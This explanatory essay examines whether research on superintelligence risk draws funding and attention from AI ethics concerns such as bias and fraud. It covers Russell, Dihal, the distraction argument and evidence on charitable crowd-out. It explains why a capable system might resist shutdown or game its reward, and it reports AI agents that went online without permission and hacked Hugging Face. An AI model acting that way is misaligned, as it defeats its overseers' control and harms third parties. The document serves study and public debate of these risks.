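# Does research on superintelligence take money and attention from other AI threats?

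## Superintelligence, other AI threats and the start of the dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A small research field studies how such a system could endanger people and how its makers might prevent that. Critics argue that this field takes money, talent and public attention from other dangers of AI, such as biased algorithms, surveillance, fraud and job loss, some of which already hurt people. Most of the dispute has been between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who both distrust the way companies develop AI but disagree about what to fear from it.

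### Why a superintelligence might escape control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later definitions stay close to his. A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Such AI would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people in all areas without necessarily surpassing them.

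The fear of losing control of AI starts from the ordinary engineering problem that people are bad at writing down what they want. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. Its owner can switch it off and change the goal, but this might not work with a far more capable system, even one with no wish to live. If a system selects whichever actions best complete its task, staying on is useful for nearly every task, because the system can't complete anything while it is off. Information, resources and freedom of action are also useful for nearly every task. Such a system would therefore treat shutdown as an obstacle to plan around, and it may succeed if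 it plans better than its operators.

Russell and his co-authors treated this as a problem that research could make progress on, and pointed to early work on "corrigible" systems, which are designed to have no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. Other computer scientists doubt the premise. Yann LeCun argues that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in, though this does not fully answer the argument above, in which the incentive comes from the task. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect AI to remain a tool that people and organisations control.

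An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control to a superintelligence are all candidates, so a person can worry a great deal about existential risk and hardly at all about superintelligence.

### The other threats

"Other AI threats" covers every risk from AI except loss of control to a superintelligence. The main ones, with an example of each:

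- Bias: a model that learned from biased data refuses a woman the credit card limit that it would grant to a man with identical qualifications, a case that Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* uses.
- Fraud: a con artist claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers and planted the claim across the internet. When victims checked with a search engine, its AI answer confirmed the story, according to Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), a local opinion piece.
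- Surveillance: a government uses AI to search camera footage, phone calls and emails in quantities that no police force has the staff to go through.
- Job loss: an insurer replaces its actuaries with a model.
- Autonomous weapons: a drone selects and attacks a target without a human decision, and no particular officer answers for the mistake when the target turns out to be a school bus.
- Catastrophic misuse: terrorists use AI to design a virus that spreads easily and kills.

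Present harms are the threats on this list that already hurt people, and they clearly include bias and fraud. The designed virus is still a forecast, like superintelligence, but it belongs among the other AI threats. The usual division between present harms and superintelligence leaves it out.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in autumn 2026 in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now named AI as Normal Technology after their 2025 essay, concedes to the safety community that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even leaving superintelligence aside. Its main example is pandemics. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least eleven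 high-level panels have made recommendations since the influenza pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. The newsletter piece argues that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation, an explanation that does not involve competition from other causes. This matters for the whole dispute because a threat can be underfunded for years without having lost money to anything else.

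### Studying the danger and building the machine

The phrase "superintelligence research" has two nearly opposite uses, since it can mean building superintelligence or studying its dangers. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. TechCentral.ie's *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025), which covered the appeal a day later, uses "research" to mean building. The signatories did not object to people studying the dangers, and several of them do so for a living.

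Two weeks later, Microsoft joined the companies trying to build superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a "Superintelligence Team" that he would lead to research and build such systems, with a preference for specialised ones in fields like medicine. He also wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that these systems would be safe.

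Superintelligence research, in this dispute, means the study of the dangers of superintelligence and ways to prevent them. It does not include work to build the systems, which is AI development. Counting Microsoft's engineers and data centres as superintelligence research would greatly inflate the total, because that money pays for the technology the researchers are worried about. The distinction is less clear inside AI companies, where the same people may train a model and study how to keep it under control.

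### AI safety and AI ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the AI safety community to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects any superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned the philosophical worry into engineering questions, such as how to keep a system from doing damage on the way to its goal or gaming its reward as the vacuum cleaner does, and how people can supervise work too complex for them to check. Later researchers added interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, and "control", methods for limiting the damage a model could do if it misbehaves. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has heavily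 influenced the community and treats existential risk as a moral priority.

AI ethics has its roots in applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers study whether systems already in use treat people unfairly, try to identify who is responsible for any harm, and press for automated decisions that the people affected can understand. Timnit Gebru is among the best known. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she became known for research on racial and social bias, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific publication, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

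In the credit card case, a safety researcher would tend to ask whether the model pursued the objective the bank intended, while an ethics researcher would ask whose interests that objective served and what history of lending the training data reflected.

Roytburg and Miller say separate funding helps keep the two communities apart, but they do not name funders. The best-known donors to AI safety have ties to effective altruism, especially the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Established American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have supported AI ethics, including Gebru's institute. Universities and AI companies employ people from both communities.

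The labels "safety" and "ethics" fit badly, though. Someone who checks a medical model for errors works on safety in the everyday sense, and the case for preventing extinction is an ethical one. Roytburg and Miller's own data also show overlap between the two fields. They sorted 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a list of keywords for each field. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers used terms from both lists, but among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record, while 27 per cent wrote purely on safety and 22 per cent purely on ethics. This method exaggerates the mixture somewhat, since one stray term is enough for a paper to count as mixed.

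Their main finding, that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp, points the other way. That figure is hard to reconcile with half of the authors belonging wholly to neither camp. A second result, that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors carry 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps, means little, because the share is still 86.4 per cent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" are assigned at random. There is better evidence of distance between the camps. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. The gap is therefore real, but much narrower than talk of a schism suggests.

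### From one agenda to an open quarrel

In January 2015 one document could still cover both sets of concerns. The Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico, and nearly 7,000 people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had signed it by the time the accompanying research agenda appeared in *AI Magazine* later that year. The agenda, by Russell and colleagues, is the source of the vacuum cleaner example. Its short-term half covers unemployment and inequality, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its long-term half covers systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Both halves include the same four technical headings (verification, validity, security and control), so the question of how a car returns control to its driver appears under the same heading as whether a superintelligence would accept being turned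 off.

They asked only for "a modest investment" in the long-term half. They argued that some research now is justified if the chance of success in building such systems is more than negligible, just as homeowners buy insurance although their houses will probably never burn down. This argument for spending something is hard to fault, but they gave no figure and no reason to take the money from the short-term half.

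The unity of 2015 was partly diplomatic. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the agenda, was looking for common ground between signatories who considered superintelligence an existential risk and others, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the risk was maligning their field. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and Kanta Dihal's review of it (2020) appeared as that common ground shrank. In August 2022 Vox described two camps that sometimes strongly disliked each other. Ethics researchers complained that the other side obsessed over problems that might never arise, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agreed that some people working on long-term policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems". Many in the safety camp regarded much of the ethics work at AI companies as public relations. Vox also noted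 that the two camps were often studying the same thing, since a better understanding of a model's inner workings helps researchers find both deception and discrimination.

The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter, with Musk again among the signatories, asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. It listed propaganda and lost jobs among the risks, along with loss of control. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the risks of language models responded within days. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. In May hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for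 AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention bias or fraud. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and critics suspected that they would rather discuss a distant catastrophe than answer questions about the products they were selling.

The October 2025 appeal returned to the longer list. According to Hardin, the signatories' reasons ranged from economic displacement, civil liberties, human dignity and national security to extinction. Russell signed, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoğlu.

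Since September 2026, the argument can no longer be described as one between two camps. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) discusses his resignation alongside recent disclosures by both companies that their AI agents had gone onto the internet without permission; in OpenAI's case, swarms of agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development. The guide also lists other factions, including "accelerationists" who want no restraint and a populist right that distrusts the companies.

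The safety community has therefore gained both allies and powerful opponents. President Trump called its warnings a hoax, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans, as The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported. Later in the year Meta's chief AI officer wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a member of Congress who wants a ban.

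Leading figures in AI ethics hold much the same position as in 2023. Gebru, who received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, told CNN that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry leaves discrimination and concentrated power in the background. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes up Bender's complaint that journalists defer to people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and treat everyone else as a sceptic on the sidelines. *AI as Normal Technology* instead argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety.

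### A question of fact and a question of value

Critics argue that a fixation on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from people whom AI already harms, and delays justice for them. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument." It raises the factual question of whether other AI threats lose money, press coverage, legislation or researchers when superintelligence research gains them. It also raises the question of how much each should get, which depends on how likely loss of control is, what more research would achieve, and how one weighs people AI hurts today against people it might kill later.

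Whether superintelligence research takes money and attention from work on other AI threats is a separate question from whether it should. A donor may accept that it takes money from work on bias and defend the transfer because the stakes are higher. Another may find that no money has moved and still think that work on bias gets far too little. A good survey or a count of news stories could disprove Gebru's remark to CNN, which is largely a factual claim, but not the home insurance argument of 2015, which is about value.

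## What Russell argues and what Dihal concludes

In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues asked for only "a modest investment" in research on systems that surpass people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argued that this research should begin at once, although he thought superintelligence was quite unlikely to arrive within a few years. Kanta Dihal, who then led a project on stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the book and credited him with a warning about neglecting other AI threats. That warning is much harder to find in the book than his case for starting early.

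### Why start early

Russell objects to the idea that a problem several decades away can wait. He argues that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to look for a way to deflect it. If a defence took forty years to build, work would have to begin by 2029. Since nobody can say in advance how long the work will take, the sensible course is to begin straight away.

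The arrival date of superintelligence is also unknown. Russell takes an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the newspaper report over breakfast the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example can't show that breakthroughs usually come earlier than experts expect, and Russell also describes experts who expected them too soon. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, expected a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract thought in a single summer. Russell's argument depends only on experts being bad at predicting when breakthroughs will come, which they generally seem to be.

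The asteroid example is less helpful for deciding how much to do. A certain impact would justify the worldwide emergency project that Russell imagines, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence will escape control. He also mentions a closer parallel, NASA's planetary defence programme. It works on possible solutions although no known asteroid poses a significant risk over the next hundred years, though astronomers had yet to find about 74 per cent of the near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet. An uncertain danger may justify only a small permanent programme. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to start, but it does not show how much to spend.

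Early work must also still be useful when the dangerous system arrives, which is hard to ensure. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expected AI to move back within a decade from large neural networks towards modular systems built on logic and probability, though he admitted that many in the field disagreed. The decade is not over, but the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks. A safety method designed for the systems he expected might not work on these networks, so the case for starting early is stronger for work on general questions than for work on detailed designs.

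Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, compared fear of superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is far off and easy to manage, and that people may never attempt what would cause it. Russell replies that companies and governments are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He thinks AI development is more like a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. He also takes Ng literally, arguing that Mars can support nobody, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it. That is why the groups planning to send people there are developing life-support systems.

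Russell's argument is a good answer to the objection that worrying about superintelligence is premature, and Microsoft's announcement of a "Superintelligence Team" in 2025 supports his claim that people are trying to build it. But a critic could accept all of this and still prefer to spend the next million dollars on addressing fraud or bias.

### The size of the research programme

Russell's proposed remedy gives some idea of how much work he wanted. In what he calls the "standard model", AI developers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. In his alternative, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it is initially uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what people do. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine treats this as evidence that it is about to do something the person does not want. Since it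 aims to avoid that, it has a reason to let the person switch it off.

Learning the preferences is the difficult part. The blogger Scott Alexander retells Russell's example of a robot and its owner in *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex. The robot has strong evidence that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the day might matter, no amount of evidence will lead it to the right answer. If it considers every possible influence, down to the minute and the room she is standing in, it will never learn anything general about her. Russell acknowledged that no working system solved this kind of problem.

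In his 2022 essay, Russell says researchers still need to rebuild search, game playing, planning and the other branches of AI without assuming a fixed, known objective. Other open problems belong to philosophy and social science, such as how a machine should act when people want different things or when their preferences change. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias, attributes Russell's insistence on starting now, "even eighty years in advance", to the size of the task.

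### Misuse of existing AI and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Russell devotes a chapter, 29 of the 256 pages of his main text, to the misuse of AI and its effects on society. He describes surveillance that would in effect give every citizen a personal secret policeman, along with deepfakes, biased decisions about loans and parole, and automated blackmail. In 2015 he suggested to a computer security expert that blackmail systems might soon learn from the money they extracted, and the expert told him this was already happening.

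Russell uses housepainters to explain job loss. With a brush one hair wide, a house takes thousands of person-years to paint, so almost nobody hires a painter. Wider brushes make the work cheap enough for ordinary homeowners, and employment rises. Once one person can manage a hundred painting robots, very few painters have work. An industry that gained jobs from earlier technology may therefore lose them to the next improvement.

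Russell objects to autonomous weapons mainly because they can be used on a huge scale. They need no individual human supervision, so an army that buys a million times more of them can do a million times more killing. An attack could grow from a hundred casualties to a hundred thousand without crossing a clear threshold like the one that separates nuclear weapons from conventional ones. He did not think such weapons were the main source of existential risk, but he campaigned against them anyway. This work included instigating *Slaughterbots*, a widely viewed 2017 video about small killer drones, according to a note in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article Russell based on a chapter of the book for the October 2019 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*.

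The campaign is better evidence of Russell's priorities than the length of a chapter, because a researcher who spends time on one cause has less for another. He clearly did not treat superintelligence as the only threat from AI, though it is less clear how he would have divided a budget between superintelligence and other threats.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander said he thought the chapter on misuse exaggerated present harms. He complained that algorithmic bias received far too much press, and pointed out that automation did not yet seem to be destroying jobs overall. He suspected that Russell had included familiar worries partly to make the unfamiliar one, superintelligence, easier to accept.

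### "A couple of bright people"

Near the end of his chapter on the AI debate, Russell quotes a joke from Alexander's blog. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. They disagree only about which of these two recommendations to stress.

Alexander's "couple of bright people" is not Russell's estimate of how many people the problem needs. After the quotation, Russell repeats the part about preliminary aspects in his own words, but not that phrase. Ten pages earlier in the book, he writes that avoiding the risks requires "a substantial amount of work", including rebuilding the foundations of AI. His *IEEE Spectrum* article leaves out Alexander's joke and ends with nearly the same sentence about substantial work, so the book and the article are consistent.

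### Dihal's review

Dihal (2020) reviewed Russell's book in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, published in the February issue of *Physics Today*. She admired the book's clear explanations and humour, and called its treatment of current ethical issues commendable. She mainly complained that too many people write about the dangers of superintelligence rather than more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice. She wished Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already causes enough problems.

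In the next paragraph, however, Dihal reports Russell as concluding that researchers should study superintelligence, but that too much attention to it may leave other AI threats "understudied and underfunded". This is hard to reconcile with her complaint, because a writer who had reached that conclusion would already have addressed most of the question she says he left out.

Russell does not draw this conclusion in the chapter on misuse, the chapter on the debate or the closing discussion of governance, where one would expect it. His remarks there tend the other way. He lists the claim that there are "more important things to focus on" among the ways in which people avoid the problem. That claim is close to Dihal's own objection, and Russell never properly answers it. Under the heading "Whataboutery" he replies to people who ask about the benefits of AI, but not to people who ask about its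 other dangers. He mentions funding in reply to those who want to keep quiet about the risks to protect AI's budget, pointing out that nobody would fund research to reduce the risks if nobody knew about them.

He also seems to have thought that other threats were receiving more attention than superintelligence. Researchers had paid "a good deal of attention" to removing bias, he writes, and had found methods that satisfy several definitions of fairness, though not all at once. Journalists had written thousands of articles about robots taking jobs, and research centres on the subject were opening around the world. The World Economic Forum had counted nearly three hundred efforts to develop ethical principles for AI. But he saw "very little thought" about what would happen if AI development reached its goal.

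A remark elsewhere in the book may have prompted Dihal's sentence, but it would be hard to reconcile with these passages. It is safer to treat the sentence as her reading of Russell than to cite Russell in support of it.

Dihal agrees that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but she stresses "a few". Her reasons are weaker than her position. She judges superintelligence within our children's lifetime to be a much smaller risk than catastrophic global warming or a world war, but she gives no estimates and doesn't compare it with other AI threats. She also points to the electricity that AI consumes, for example in the servers behind driverless cars, but AI development would still use that electricity if every superintelligence researcher changed jobs.

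Dihal's complaint about attention is more persuasive, and it is compatible with Russell's complaint about neglect, because a subject can be covered in many popular books while very few researchers work on it. Dihal had popular writing in mind, and lists three earlier books, by Nick Bostrom, Murray Shanahan and Max Tegmark. Russell was comparing research on control with the resources that go into making AI more capable.

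### What it would mean not to dominate

The view that superintelligence research should proceed but not dominate is reasonable, whether or not Russell held it. But people who accept that wording could disagree about almost everything in practice.

They might want to limit the share of funding that goes to superintelligence. A foundation with $100 million for research on AI risks could, for instance, cap superintelligence research at $20 million. Russell's "substantial amount of work" could fit within such a limit. In 2019 he put investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year. One per cent of ten billion is $100 million, enough to pay several hundred researchers.

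Or they might want a limit on the share of attention, such as news coverage and legislators' time. This would differ from a limit on money, because an open letter costs almost nothing and can occupy the newspapers for weeks. Dihal's complaint is mostly about attention. The conclusion she attributes to Russell goes further, suggesting that too much attention to superintelligence may cause underfunding elsewhere. That factual claim requires evidence about where money went.

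Someone else might mean that we should work on bias and fraud now and superintelligence later. Russell's timing argument is a direct objection to this order, because work on superintelligence may have to start first if that problem takes the longest to solve. A funder persuaded by both Russell and Dihal could start a small superintelligence programme immediately and spend most of the budget on present harms.

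### Russell's later statements

Russell returned to present harms in a 2022 essay for a collection from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He lists cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation, inequality, bias and autonomous weapons, praises the other contributors for their work on these issues, and then turns to his own concern, general-purpose AI. He calls for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, similar to city planning for buildings, because he doubts that the market will sort this out. He also describes research on the social context of AI as "lamentably only recent". This is the closest he comes to the conclusion Dihal reported, but he does not blame superintelligence research for the delay. His essay suggests a division of labour between researchers working on different threats.

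His position on prohibition changed more. In *Human Compatible* he thought a retreat from AI research was unlikely and very difficult to bring about, and in the joke he quoted, neither side wanted a ban. Yet he signed the October 2025 appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe. This is narrower than a ban on AI research, but it would require far more of governments than having a few people work on preliminary questions. The appeal could compete with bias and fraud for legislators' time, though a prohibition would not in itself take grants from researchers who study those problems.

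## Opportunity cost, crowding out and distraction

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a laboratory that studies how to control a superintelligence, and a critic objects that the grant came at the expense of work on biased algorithms. The critic might mean that checking algorithms for bias would have been a better use of the money, which is a claim about opportunity cost. Or the critic might mean that the foundation would otherwise have spent the $10 million on those checks, which is a claim about crowding out. A third complaint, distraction, is that publicity about superintelligence makes people care less about bias. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

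The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best use its owner could have made of it instead. Every grant has one, because nobody can spend the same dollar twice. For a grant for work on bias, it may be the value of superintelligence research that nobody did, so the existence of an opportunity cost favours neither side. It also doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Bias audits might have been the best alternative use of the foundation's $10 million even if its staff would never have considered them.

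Crowding out happens when spending on one cause reduces spending on another. It depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money, regardless of how much good that would have done. If the foundation cancelled $10 million of bias audits to pay for the laboratory, but malaria treatment would have done more good than either, the grant crowded out the bias audits, but its opportunity cost was the malaria treatment.

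According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk lowers concern about present harms or action on them. This could be true even if every grant for work on bias continued. Crowding out could also happen without distraction, for example if a foundation moved money from one laboratory to another without any voter or journalist noticing. The two may be linked, since donors might lose interest in fraud after the public does, but that would need separate evidence.

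### The crowd-out rate

The crowd-out rate is the amount that work on other AI threats loses for each dollar added to superintelligence research:

crowd-out rate = −(change in spending on other AI threats) ÷ (change in spending on superintelligence research)

Both changes are measured against what would otherwise have happened, not against the previous year. Suppose spending on bias rises from $50 million to $60 million in a year when superintelligence research receives an extra $10 million. If spending on bias would have reached $65 million without that extra money, the extra money reduced it by $5 million, and the rate is 0.5 even though both budgets grew. Whether budgets rise or fall is therefore not enough to show whether crowding out occurred.

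Three imaginary donors, who each give $10 million to superintelligence research, show how much the rate can vary.

| Donor | What the donor would otherwise have done | Change in spending on other AI threats | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed budget for AI | Spent the $10 million on other AI threats | −$10 million | 1 |
| Usually funds pandemic work | Spent the $10 million on pandemic work | 0 | 0 |
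| Is new to AI | Given nothing to AI, but now adds $2 million for bias audits | +$2 million | −0.2 |

Together they add $30 million to superintelligence research, and work on other AI threats loses a net $8 million. The combined rate is 8 ÷ 30, or about 0.27.

The donor with the fixed AI budget has fungible money, meaning the donor would move it between the two causes. The pandemic donor's $10 million is not fungible in this sense, because work on bias or fraud would never have received it. Pandemic work still loses the full amount, but this does not count as a loss to work on other AI threats. For the donor who is new to AI, the two causes are complements, since one gains when the other does.

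Real donors probably fall between these cases. A donor who would otherwise have spent 40 per cent of the grant on other AI threats has a rate of 0.4. Other funders may also react. If another foundation replaces $4 million of the bias auditors' lost grant, the combined rate in the example drops from 0.27 to 0.13. A researcher who traces only one donor's decision may therefore overstate the loss to the field.

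### The full argument against superintelligence research

Critics who want to move money from superintelligence research to other AI threats need more than the fact that one cause is well funded and the other is not. Their argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligence research and work on other AI threats draw on a shared, limited pool of resources.
2. Superintelligence research takes resources from this pool that other AI threats would otherwise have received.
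3. What the other AI threats lose is worth more than what superintelligence research gains.

One could test whether research on superintelligence and work on other AI threats draw on a shared, limited pool by looking at how funders set their budgets. A foundation might consider proposals of both kinds and still raise its total whenever it receives more good ones, in which case the pool is shared but not very limited. The limits can also differ between resources. A legislature has a limited number of days in a session, whereas a billionaire who gives away one per cent of a fortune could easily give two.

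It is hard to establish whether superintelligence research takes money from work on other AI threats, such as bias, because nobody can observe what donors would have done otherwise. The best evidence would come from an outside event that changed funding for superintelligence research and would not otherwise affect work on bias, such as the sudden bankruptcy of a large donor. If other funders then moved money from bias to fill the gap, that would show that the two fields compete for the same money. Rejected applications and interviews with grant-makers would also help, although donors may not want to admit that they dropped one cause for another. Trends in grants are weaker evidence, since a general boom in AI can raise both budgets and hide a transfer between them.

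How much good a dollar does in superintelligence research, compared with work on other AI threats, depends on probabilities and values. The crowd-out rate determines how large the difference must be for extra spending on superintelligence to do net harm. At a rate of 0.27, each extra dollar for superintelligence research takes 27 cents from work on other AI threats. Setting aside the lost pandemic work, the extra spending does net harm only if a dollar spent on other AI threats achieves at least 3.75 times as much as a dollar spent on superintelligence research. At a rate of 1, it would only have to achieve more than a dollar spent on superintelligence research. If the rate is negative, the crowding-out argument fails however valuable work on bias is, because that work gains money.

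### A philosophical reconstruction of the distraction argument

Most statements of the distraction argument appear in newspapers, interviews and blogs, and leave out some of these steps. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to put the argument into a form that philosophers could assess. They drew on a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and remarks by Timnit Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but readers can check its reasoning.

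In their version, the argument begins with the premise that public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislation on AI that does not exist yet.

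The other premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today. Together the premises imply that the discussion does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from addressing present harms.

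They accept that investment grew. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the growth. They suggest that ChatGPT's success attracted investors, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. This order of events is more plausible, though the warnings may have added to the hype later. They also point out that more investment in AI could pay for work on present harms.

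Swoboda and colleagues attribute technology executives' prominence in AI policy debates to the money and power the executives already had. They note that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. They think self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but companies also push for it in many industries where nobody talks about extinction.

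Their evidence about how AI companies frame the discussion is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company's reaction to a public embarrassment is little evidence of what it prefers to discuss at other times. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company could do this and still prefer to talk in public about distant dangers.

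In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The veto is good evidence that fear of catastrophe did not control his decisions. It is weaker evidence that such fears did not distract from other AI threats, because the legislature had spent time on the bill before it reached him.

The paper's crucial objection is to the inference from the four effects to distraction. Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", which amounts to denying that the pool is limited. They concede "some" distraction. For example, a regulator who worries about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while one who worries about existential risk might consider that ineffective. The two would then disagree about how to use the same staff.

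The paper shows that critics have mostly asserted causation without proving it, but it does not show that there is no distraction. Part of the case against distraction is that interest in present harms held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. But as with the two rising budgets, that interest might have grown faster otherwise. The reconstruction also requires critics to show more than they need to, because any one of the four effects might be enough to cause some distraction. And because it concerns public discussion, it has little bearing on the possibility that a foundation quietly transfers a grant.

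### What charity studies reveal about fixed pools

Economists have tested whether people have a fixed budget for good causes, so that a new cause can grow only at the expense of old ones. They have studied ordinary charity, where the data are much better than for AI research. Gee and Meer (2019) reviewed this literature in *The Altruism Budget* and called the evidence "decidedly mixed". Many laboratory experiments find that people who have a new reason to give to one charity give less to others. But these experiments are artificial and often offer only two or three charities, and two large studies of real donations had different results.

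*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) studied charitable giving after tornadoes in the United States. Nobody can predict when a tornado will strike, so if donations rise in a year when one kills people nearby, the tornado is a likely cause. The study covered 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017, which on average each killed four people and destroyed more than $50 million of property. It measured giving by the charitable deductions that taxpayers claimed in about 27,000 postal areas. These deductions include gifts to every kind of registered charity, so the total would not change if donors moved money from an art museum to the Red Cross.

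Total donations from people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path rose by $2.21 million for each additional death. Deaths stand in for the disaster's overall severity, since injuries and damage rise with them. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $1.09 million and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about $4.3 million. It is therefore fairly good evidence that giving is not completely fixed, but a poor guide to how much giving can grow.

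Deryugina and Marx also examined charities' tax filings. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado received about $740,000 more per death. Those further away in the same state, where the additional donors lived, had no significant loss. In the abstract of an earlier version, Deryugina and Marx ruled out substitution above 16 per cent, in effect a crowd-out rate above 0.16, but they dropped this figure from the later abstract. They could not check whether donors gave less to charities in other states. The data on deductions also exclude the roughly 70 per cent of households that do not itemise, although the other 30 per cent make about 84 per cent of individual donations.

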